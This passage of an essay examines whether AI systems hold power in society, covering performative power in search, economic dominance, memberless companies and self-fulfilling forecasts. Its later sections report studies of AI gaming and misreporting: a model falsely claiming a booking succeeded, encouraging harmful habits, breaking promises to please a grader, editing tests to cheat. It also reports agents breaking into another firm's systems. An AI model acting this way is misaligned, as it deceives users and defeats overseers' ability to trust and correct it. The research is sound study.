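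Because the formula takes the largest possible effect, it measures what a company could do, even if the company never does it. An investigator doesn't need to know what the company wants or how its algorithm works. The formula doesn't measure harm, and Hardt and colleagues stress that inferring harm from power takes a separate argument.

They also show mathematically that competition and outside options reduce this power. If ten companies share users equally, a change by one affects only a tenth of them. If all ten collude, they have as much power as a monopoly. Competing AI models could have a similar effect without collusion if their makers train them on similar data and they share a slant. Weber's minister, who protects herself by getting a second opinion, would gain little by asking another model with the same slant.

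In *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured performative power in online search. The background to the study was the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. The researchers could not change Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it. For each search, the extension randomly chose whether to leave the page unchanged, swap two of the top three ordinary results, or hide advertisements or shopping boxes.

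Eighty-five people used the extension between September 2023 and January 2024. They made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after data cleaning, almost all on Google. Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place. It lost more than half of its clicks when moved down two places. On pages with shopping boxes, the top result received 66% fewer clicks when the extension moved it down one place and showed the advertisements and boxes than when the extension left it first and hid them.

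Whichever result came first received the most clicks on average. Relevance mattered too, since Google's usual top result attracted more clicks in first place than its replacements did there.

The experiment also provides some evidence about visibly bad advice. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small because users notice when results get worse. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation, had to stop after a week for that reason. But in an initial test of the new extension, users' feedback gave no sign that they had noticed the swaps. This fits the example of the official, where small changes among plausible options changed a substantial share of decisions, while large ones were noticeable.

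The researchers personally recruited a convenience sample, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. Little is at stake in clicking on a link, while refusing someone a flat may worry a conscientious official. The experiment shows that the order of a list can have a large effect on what people choose, but not how much officials would defer to an AI system.

### Whether some AI systems are already centres of power

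*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes the stronger claim that some AI systems are already centres of power in their own right, and that policymakers should treat them as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses. It doesn't claim that these systems are conscious or should have legal personhood. It compares them to companies, which lawmakers came to treat as actors because people already had to deal with them that way.

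One proposal is that something counts as an actor when others must organise their behaviour around it and treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and when they cannot easily bypass or override it. Its examples are a fraud-detection system whose alert leads a bank to freeze an account and a navigation system that redirects millions of drivers.

A traffic light meets most of it too. Drivers plan around it, treat a red light as an order and can't easily bypass it. But it isn't a centre of power, because the highways department sets its timing and can remove it. To have power in its own right, a system would need a large capacity to steer people, and it would also have to be hard for anyone else to change its output or stop using it.

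Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe several systems that fail this additional test. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool after finding that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". In August 2020, after A-level exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, the English exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical formula to set students' grades. The formula lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned it four days after the results came out. While in use, its capacity to steer was close to total, since a different formula would have produced different grades. It still fails the test because Ofqual had chosen it and ministers could drop it.

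Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that AI's legitimacy is "entirely derivative" and can collapse after a single public failure. That alone doesn't refute their claim, because the Frankish mayors of the palace also had derivative legitimacy, which came from the kings. The difference is that by the end the kings could not dismiss their mayors.

A better argument for their claim is that organisations depend on a system once they have redesigned their procedures around it and their staff have learned to work with it. Removing it then becomes expensive, even if everyone still has the right to do so. The abandoned systems are also a biased sample, since they failed in public. A system that was slanted only in difficult cases would probably not be among them.

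Their example of a healthcare algorithm is closer to that situation. American hospitals chose patients for extra care using software that estimated how ill people were from how much their care was likely to cost. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They found the problem by comparing the software's scores with patients' health records, which a hospital that only followed the scores would have had no reason to do.

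The software clearly steered care, but that didn't make it an independent centre of power, because its developer could still change what it predicted. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the hospitals had lost control of one of their goals, helping the sickest patients, but the software had not gained that control because it could not set a goal of its own. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues show that AI systems can shape important outcomes, but they don't measure how much those outcomes would change if the systems' output did, or how hard it would be to remove the systems. Without both measurements, their claim that these systems hold power independently remains unproven.

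## Economic dominance and when it turns into control

Ministers could drop Ofqual's grading formula within four days because little else depended on it. A system that earned a large part of a country's income would be much harder to drop, so many people expect economic dominance to bring control. Economic dominance could mean that AI does most of the work, that it makes most of the decisions to buy, sell and invest, or that it or its owners receive most of the income. Any one of these can easily be true without the others. On a mechanised farm, machines do most of the work, the farmer decides what to plant, and the bank that holds the mortgage may take most of the profit.

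### Work, decisions and income in 2026

If AI had taken over most of the work in the United States, either people's working hours would have fallen sharply or output would have jumped. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows neither. In the third quarter of 2026, hours worked in businesses outside farming were 0.2% higher than a year earlier, and output was 2.3% higher. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, faster than in the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947. National averages can hide large changes in particular jobs, such as programming.

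Software has made a large share of the decisions in stock markets for years. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission noted that estimates typically put high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, at half of all share trading or more. Most of those programs followed rules that people had written, and firms that hold shares so briefly have little use for the votes attached to them. But on 6 May 2010 automated selling helped push the Dow Jones index about 9% below the previous day's close, before most of the loss reversed within minutes. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades and regulators introduced automatic trading pauses, so people still set the rules of the market.

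Running a business takes a wider range of decisions. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but the company's first review, *Project Vend*, concluded that it made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. Anthropic's report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), says staff had goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop became profitable with newer models and tools, though legal problems and manipulative customers still caused trouble.

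Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs, which had installed the shop's vending machine, moved on to whole stores and cafés within a year. At its San Francisco store, an agent called Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment* (2026). The store had taken in only $2,000 by the time *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* described it. The agent running the Stockholm café ordered 120 eggs although it had no stove, as Willison (2026) relays in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

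Agents can also deal with each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bargained over employees' belongings and closed deals without prior human approval. In one of the four runs, the employees then actually exchanged the goods. These trials show that AI can make most of the decisions in a small business or market, but the trials were tiny, and people chose to set them up.

Figures for income are better, though they measure what workers receive and are only weak evidence about AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of business output at 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since its series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a broader measure, gross domestic income, and says that 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

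The rest includes rent, interest, some taxes and an allowance for worn-out equipment as well as profits, so not all of it goes to the owners of AI. Labour's share has also been falling for decades, and GDN Online names weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites work by the economist Matthew Rognlie, who traced much of the rise in capital's share to housing and to the margins companies add to their costs. AI may have contributed to the latest fall in labour's share, but the total can't show how much.

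### Who owns what an AI earns

An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot legally own property, make contracts or go to court. Whatever it earns belongs to a person or an organisation. Shopifreaks reports that the two workers Luna hired are formally employees of Andon Labs. A shop's takings likewise belong to its owner. Under current law, most of an economy's income could go to the owners of AI, but not to AI itself.

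Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described a possible way round this in "Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC" (2014). A limited liability company, or LLC, is a legal person that can own property, and American states let its founders write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. Suppose a woman founds an LLC as its only member, the legal term for an owner. She signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program's output specifies, gives the company some money and resigns. Bayern argues that the company could continue to exist and own the money, even though nobody owned the company. The program would own nothing, but it would determine how the company used its property, and no owner could overrule it.

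Many states have based their LLC law on a uniform act that dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that an operating agreement could override this rule, because the act doesn't list it among the rules that founders must keep. He also described an arrangement in which two companies own each other, so each has a member but no person owns either.

Matthew Scherer objected in "Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues" (2018) that courts would be unlikely to read the statutes this way, since legislators did not write them to give software a legal existence. Legislatures could close this loophole, although Lynn LoPucki warned in "Algorithmic Entities" (2018) that places competing for company registrations have little incentive to do so. Even a valid memberless company would need a bank to accept it as a customer and a data centre to run its program. Creditors could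 sue it and seize its assets. If it survived all this, it would bring software closer to formal authority than Diella's title did, but only over the company's own affairs.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a company that AIs would run but that identifiable people would have to own. The owners would give an AI manager a digital certificate, and the law would recognise the company's contracts and payments only if they carried it. The manager could share limited powers with other AIs. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be able to trace every action to a human owner, and they expect the AIs to obey the law because fines would take away resources they need for their goals. The scheme deliberately separates ownership from practical control, so a court would know whom to hold responsible for the company's actions, but the owner might know little about what it was doing.

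### The East India Company and Yukos

The English East India Company is the best-known case of a business that came to rule a large territory. It received a royal charter in 1600 to trade with Asia, and for about 150 years it governed little in India beyond its own settlements. It went to war with the Mughal Empire in the 1680s and lost.

By the 1750s the empire was much weaker and the Company had a stronger army. It defeated the nawab of Bengal, the province's ruler, at Plassey in 1757, with help from commanders and bankers who had turned against him. In 1764 it beat an alliance that included the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II. The next year the emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. The nawab kept his title. The Company could now pay its soldiers out of Bengal's taxes, and it used the same taxes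 to buy goods for export.

The Company had no such advantage in Britain, where its rights came from a charter that Parliament could amend or refuse to renew. When it ran short of money in 1772, it asked the government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to regulate how it governed. Later Acts put ministers in charge of its political business and ended its trade. After a rebellion that began among the Company's Indian soldiers in 1857, Parliament transferred its territories and army to the Crown in 1858, and most of its officials stayed on as Crown employees.

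Mikhail Khodorkovsky had great wealth but no army. In 1995 the Russian government borrowed from banks against shares in state companies, and his bank, Menatep, used these deals to gain control of the oil company Yukos. By 2003 Yukos pumped about a fifth of Russia's oil, and Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, was funding opposition parties. That October armed officers arrested him at a Siberian airport. The tax authorities then demanded more than $20 billion from Yukos. In December 2004 the state auctioned Yukos's main production subsidiary to an unknown firm for about $9.35 billion, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that firm within days.

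Courts have disagreed about the motive. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that Russia had enforced the tax claims disproportionately, but found no proof that they were a pretext for destroying Yukos. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague found that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt the company and take its assets. It awarded the majority shareholders about $50 billion, but they did not get the oil fields back.

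| | Company in Bengal, 1765 | Company in Britain, 1858 | Yukos in Russia, 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed force of its own | Yes | None in Britain | None |
| Who granted its rights | An emperor it had defeated | Parliament | The Russian state |
| Could the state run the business without the owners? | Not without defeating its army | Yes, the officials stayed | Yes, the state firm took over the oil fields |

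Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that wealth brings control when the owner can enforce its own claims and nobody can revoke its rights. Today's AI companies look more like Yukos, because local police could enter their data centres and a new owner could hire their engineers. They would be more like the Company in Bengal if the police and army could not function without their systems. People who controlled those systems might then use them to seize power.

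### Owners who no longer work

Some writers expect that if AI did all the work and people lived on what they owned, people would stay in charge, as shareholders do now. Others think people would soon be owners in name only. Economists have worked out more about the income of such a society than about who would control it.

Workers have kept a large share of income partly because machines need them. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by an economist and a podcast host, observe that a third hammer adds little when people have only two hands. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, set out a model that includes a measure of how far AI can replace people. If H is the amount of human cognitive work and AI the amount of AI work, and each earns what it adds to output, people receive this share of the income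 from cognitive work:

βH^ω / (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)

Here β sets the weight of human work, and ω measures how easily AI can replace it. Suppose β is 0.5 and there is 100 times as much AI work as human work. If ω is −1, both kinds of work are essential, and people receive about 99% of the income. If ω is 0.5, AI can produce output without human work, and people receive about 9%. With 10,000 times as much AI work, the shares are about 99.99% and 1%. More AI therefore raises people's share as long as some essential work needs them, and pushes it towards zero once none does.

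In the latter case, Growiec and colleagues expect nearly all income to eventually go to the owners of computing hardware and robots, which would be scarcer than the software. Wages need not collapse, however. In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. They could be higher on average than before, even as labour's share of GDP tends towards zero.

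Most people own too little to live off their wealth. Trammell and Patel estimate that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income figure might settle at about 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same proportion and earned the same return. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

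Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* presents an argument that the distribution of wealth would then stay roughly fixed, because everyone would have equally good AI investment advice. Trammell and Patel expect the distribution to become more unequal, since the rich save more and can invest in private companies that small investors can't. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

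Governments could tax capital and share out the proceeds. Trammell and Patel think this would be easier in one way, because nobody would need high pay to motivate them to work. But capital can move abroad, and it would move faster if growth were fast. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, she can put all her new investment in the other. At a return of 5% a year, it would take her around a decade to have twice as much there as in the country that raised its tax, but at 100% it would take a year at most.

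The form of the payment also affects who has control. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by how much say they give citizens over the capital itself. A basic income leaves people with only their votes as citizens. A state investment fund lets their government vote as a shareholder, and giving each person shares lets them vote directly. Under the proposal that gives citizens the most say, each would own some equipment with a switch to shut it down, which would replace the power workers have when they strike.

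A common worry about a basic income is that the state might stop paying people whose work it no longer needs. Trammell and Ho reply that rich countries already support many people who don't work, especially the elderly. This is only partly reassuring, because pensioners live among working voters who expect to grow old themselves. A reader commenting on Patel's *Give AIs a stake in the future* objects that groups which lost all their economic power have rarely, if ever, kept their political power.

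*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) uses Europe's landed aristocracy to argue that even owning everything at the start would not be enough to keep humans in power. Landowners had most of the capital and controlled politics when industrialisation began, yet they lost their dominance within one or two centuries. In Britain, the House of Lords rejected a budget that included new land taxes in 1909, and two years later it lost the power to block such bills, though the peers kept their estates. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that many aristocrats had gained from industry as individuals, and some became industrialists. Both points can be true, since people can grow richer while their class loses power.

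Beren gives two main reasons why human owners might also lose their position. One is dilution. If existing owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they have half of it left after 69 rounds, and faster growth makes the rounds shorter. But under present law those newcomers are other people and their companies. For ownership to pass to AI, legislators would have to accept something like Bayern's memberless company or the basic private-law rights for AIs proposed in *AI Rights for Human Safety*.

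The other reason applies even without a change in the law. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers might also work too fast for people to follow. Shareholders would then be like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed minister, with a right to refuse proposals they couldn't judge. They could still compare companies' profits and replace a manager that did badly, but this would protect them better against incompetence than against a bias shared by all the available AI managers.

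In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argues that letting AIs own property might make human owners safer. The other 49 American states could overpower Alaska and take its wealth, which Guive puts at roughly $1 trillion, but doing so would make everyone else's property less secure. AIs with savings would have the same reason to leave people's property alone. Guive accepts that the argument fails if one AI becomes more powerful than everyone else combined, or if AIs coordinate so well that they can rob people without fearing each other.

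The Yukos case suggests another way it could fail. Russia's economy grew by more than 6% a year for several years after Khodorkovsky's arrest, helped by rising oil prices, so taking one owner's property did not ruin confidence in everyone else's. Investors could see him as a special case because he had challenged the president, and AIs with property of their own might see human owners who do no work the same way.

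Shareholders who want to dismiss a manager also rely on courts to uphold their votes and, if necessary, on police to enforce the ruling. If judges and police acted on the advice of AI systems as well, owners could enforce their rights only as long as that advice supported them.

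## Whether a system that only follows its programming can steer society

If judges, police officers and shareholders all acted on the advice of AI systems, someone could still object that the systems controlled nothing, because everything a machine does comes from the design, data and instructions that people give it. On this view, a machine has no purposes of its own, and control belongs to whoever supplies the purposes, so any control an AI system seems to have belongs to its makers.

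This is a serious objection. Ofqual's formula set students' grades, but nobody thinks the formula ran England's schools. The objection also applies however capable a machine becomes, since a better tool gives its owners more power. And it puts responsibility on people who can fix the problem. A bank that could blame its software for an unfair refusal would have less reason to fix it.

### From Lovelace to Samuel

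Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, gave the objection its classic form in 1843. She had translated an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. In her own *Notes by the Translator*, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She was right about that machine, since a person would have had to choose its operations and punch them into cards.

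Her next point, in the longer passage that Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* reproduces, gets less attention. She expected the engine to have "an indirect and reciprocal influence on science itself", because mathematicians would rearrange their formulas to suit it and so see them in a new light. She thought a machine that originated nothing could still change how scientists worked.

The British mathematician Alan Turing answered her a century later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He considered a version of the objection, that a machine can never surprise anyone, and replied that machines often surprised him because he rarely worked out in full what they would do. He said people who thought otherwise were assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Turing also proposed building a simple machine and teaching it with rewards and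 punishments, and he expected its teacher to know little about what was going on inside it.

A system can be unpredictable, as dice are, without controlling anything. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. His main evidence in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) was an IBM program that played checkers. It learned by adjusting how much weight it gave to factors such as the number of pieces, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that the program had escaped its programmer's fully effective control.

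His second argument was about speed. People control a machine by watching what it does and correcting it. Even if they are able to correct it, they can fail by learning too late that they need to. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. It could bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped it six months earlier.

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1981), reviewing an earlier paper of Wiener's, still called the later fears "largely unjustified"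 and complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings.

Samuel was right that nobody needs a will or magic to explain what his program did, and Wiener chose a poor example. A program that beats its author at checkers hasn't escaped his control in any way that matters, since he can switch it off and nothing outside the board depends on it. But Samuel concedes a lot by allowing for "subsidiary intentions", because an intention can follow from rules a person wrote without that person foreseeing or wanting it. The bottle factory, for example, does exactly what its owner specified. Wiener didn't think the danger required a machine with a will either. He told U.S. News & World Report, in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness" on the part of people.

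A programmer can lose control of even a simple program. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It learned nothing, and its only purpose was the one he gave it, to spread unnoticed. To stop administrators from blocking it with a fake copy, he made it install itself one time in seven even where a copy seemed to be running already. He misjudged how often it would reach computers that already had a copy, and thousands of machines slowed to a halt. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the clogged network delivered them too late. A jury later convicted him. He was responsible for what the program did, although he had lost control of it within hours.

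### Four things "programming" can mean

Morris could at least read every line of his program. For a trained model, "programming" could refer to any of four things:

| What "programming" refers to | Does the model follow it? | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| The code that runs the model | Yes, unless something malfunctions | How the computer does the arithmetic |
| The training objective | Only as far as training succeeded | What raises or lowers the score |
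| The behaviour that training produced | Yes, by definition | Nothing directly, though they can test the model and retrain it |
| The written instructions | Often | The wording |

We learn very little about a model from the fact that it always follows its code, because the same code can run a helpful model or a harmful one. The difference between them is in the weights. Saying that a model follows the behaviour it learned is even less informative, since it only means that the model does what it does.

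A model may not follow its training objective. The objective is a score that developers use to select weights, and different behaviours can earn the same score in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe two well-known cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right. A program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both looked successful in training and went wrong when circumstances changed.

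An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows how much these meanings can differ in a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The code ran as intended, but OpenAI had changed the training objective by adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the many it already used. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The model was therefore following its code and its learned behaviour while departing from OpenAI's written specification of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages flattery.

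Nobody at OpenAI intended the model to flatter users, but people there decided to release it even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did so because the formal tests looked good and the users who tried the model liked it.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A system can steer society without having learned any aim if people react to its predictions. Juan Perdomo and colleagues called this performative prediction in a 2020 paper of the same name. People's reactions can make a prediction come true or prove it wrong. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast that looks wrong afterwards because it prompted drastic action. A forecast that nobody acts on changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too far in claiming that predictions about people always have such effects.

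Suppose θ stands for a model's weights and D(θ) for the data that the world produces once people are using the model. The model's expected error is

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

where ℓ(z; θ) is its error on a case z. In ordinary machine learning the data don't depend on the model, so training can reduce the error only by improving the predictions. Here θ also determines the data, so the error can fall because the world has become easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it produces itself. A stable model looks correct to anyone who checks it against the record.

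Bank runs are the traditional example. "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy" (1948), by the sociologist Robert Merton, describes a bank that becomes insolvent because of a false rumour that it already is. Suppose a newspaper's AI system forecasts what share of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money this week. If the forecast is below 30%, depositors stay calm and 5% withdraw. If it is 30% or more, they panic and 90% withdraw, which ruins the bank. Forecasts of 20% or 50% would be wrong, but a forecast of either 5% or 90% would come true.

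Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy can't be the basis for choosing between them. If the engineers begin with a rough guess and correct it using the results, that guess can determine which forecast they end up with. If the guess is 29%, 5% of depositors withdraw and the corrected forecast is 5%. If the guess is 31%, the bank fails and the corrected forecast for the next bank like it is 90%. A small chance variation in the first batch of data could therefore determine whether several banks fail, and the system's later forecasts would all be correct either way.

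*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) traces the mathematics to 1954, when Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a public forecast can come true even though people react to it. Several such forecasts typically exist, and a system scored on accuracy could in principle pick the one that gives it the best score.

The score can even favour the worse outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe an AI system that publishes the probability p of a bank run, where readers' reactions make the true probability

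f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true. Suppose the system's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever then happens, so that higher is better. This is the same measure that developers use to train language models, with the sign reversed. The expected scores are:

| Forecast | True probability of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
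| 5.5% | 8.6% | −0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.325 |
| 97% | 93.6% | −0.252 |

The accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% score equally well, and both beat 60%, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict than an uncertain one. The best score comes from forecasting about 97%, which exaggerates a risk that the forecast itself created. A system trained to maximise this score would tend to cause a run, although the score doesn't measure whether the bank survives. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate.

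This result applies only if training accounts for the forecast's own effects. A model that learns from text written before it existed can't change that text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns about self-fulfilling forecasts but doesn't assume that models will generally try to maximise their accuracy.

One proposed remedy is a "counterfactual oracle". As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains, such a system gives the forecast that would be most accurate if nobody read it, so it gains nothing by influencing its readers. They may still react. If 35% of depositors would withdraw without a forecast, the system would report 35%, and in the newspaper example 90% would then withdraw. The design removes the incentive to steer people, but the system could still have a great deal of performative power.

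### Systems that gain by changing people

A news app usually makes thousands of predictions a day about the same readers, so its effects on them can accumulate. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in the data it will later receive. If developers score a recommender on how well it predicts clicks, its score can rise because it models readers better, or because inflammatory articles have driven away moderate readers and the ones who remain are easier to predict.

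Whether a system learns to exploit this depends on details of its training that may seem unrelated. In Krueger and colleagues' simplest test, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess in any single round is zero for both. But a guess above 0.5 for one number makes the other exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds just over 0.25 to the expected squared error in its own round and removes σ², the variance of the other number, from the next. Over many rounds, this lowers the total expected error if σ² is larger than the amount added.

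Under ordinary training, the learners did not find the trick, because each adjustment reduced only the current round's error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Learners that happened to guess high now had an advantage when they were compared, and in many runs they learned to exploit it, even though error was measured the same way as before. In a simulated news feed, recommenders trained with this method shifted users' interests earlier, faster and further than those trained without it. An engineer might adopt the method just to tune a setting, without intending to change users' interests.

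Chatbots can have a similar incentive if developers train them on users' ratings. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. The simulated users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of going.

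In therapy-style conversations, most of the simulated users gave good ratings for sound advice, but some gave them when the model encouraged harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged their habits, while advising everyone else appropriately. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change. Adding safety examples to training improved test scores more than behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

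El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. One model's social media posts beat those of its untrained version in 57.5% of comparisons, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other's sales pitches won 55.9% of the time, while misrepresentation rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Although the models had instructions to stay truthful, harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm; in the tenth, disinformation fell. Real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the improvement in persuasiveness was not limited to simulated audiences.

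All these users and voters were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their settings was unrealistic. The flattering version of GPT-4o is better evidence that ratings can have such an effect in practice, though OpenAI could not say how much the ratings had contributed.

Models can also influence people who never rate them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that language models edit text very differently from human editors, altering its meaning and making it more emotional and more argumentative. Over years, such influence could change what people want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for when a system shapes its users' wishes and then appears to serve them. This would be the kind of power Lukes described, though possibly with nobody exercising it.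 The idea remains a warning, since nobody has measured such a change over years of use.

### An aim that nobody wrote down

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, looked for a more general aim. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell which of these the model has learned by watching it.

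The researchers therefore separated the two. They wrote descriptions of imaginary worlds, used a language model to turn them into thousands of memos, news articles and academic papers, and trained copies of the model on these. One copy learned from documents in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy learned from documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what was rewarded or preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the model had nothing to imitate. If G is the grader, U is the users and R is how often the model writes in style f, the measure is

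R(G prefers f, U prefers the alternative) − R(G prefers the alternative, U prefers f)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, though it had trouble with the model trained to please users.

They then tested four snapshots from one training run of a version of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. The tests included conflicts between the grader and each of three others: users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Its preferences among the other three changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to all documents.

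A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. This is how often it broke the promise:

| | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 40% | 24% |
| Late snapshot | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot also responded much more strongly than the early one in a test that involved falsifying reports to a regulator. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a clear example, the model noted in its written reasoning that leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then worked out that the grader would run tests that would fail if the task was unfinished, and it broke its promise.

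Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run of one company's model, which had no safety training. Most of the study's tests were short programming tasks. Training a model on thousands of false documents may also change it in unintended ways. But there are signs of the same tendency elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of taking a grader into account without mentioning one. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

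The o3 result is hard to fit into Samuel's account. OpenAI's staff wrote graders to reward correct solutions, and satisfying the grader works as a strategy on nearly all such tasks. That strategy is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, because it arose from rules that people had specified. Yet the late snapshot usually acted on it even when its documents said that the company's leadership wanted the opposite. None of this requires the model to want anything, since Højmark and colleagues measured only how its behaviour changed with what it had learned about the grader.

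### Who is in control when nobody chose the direction

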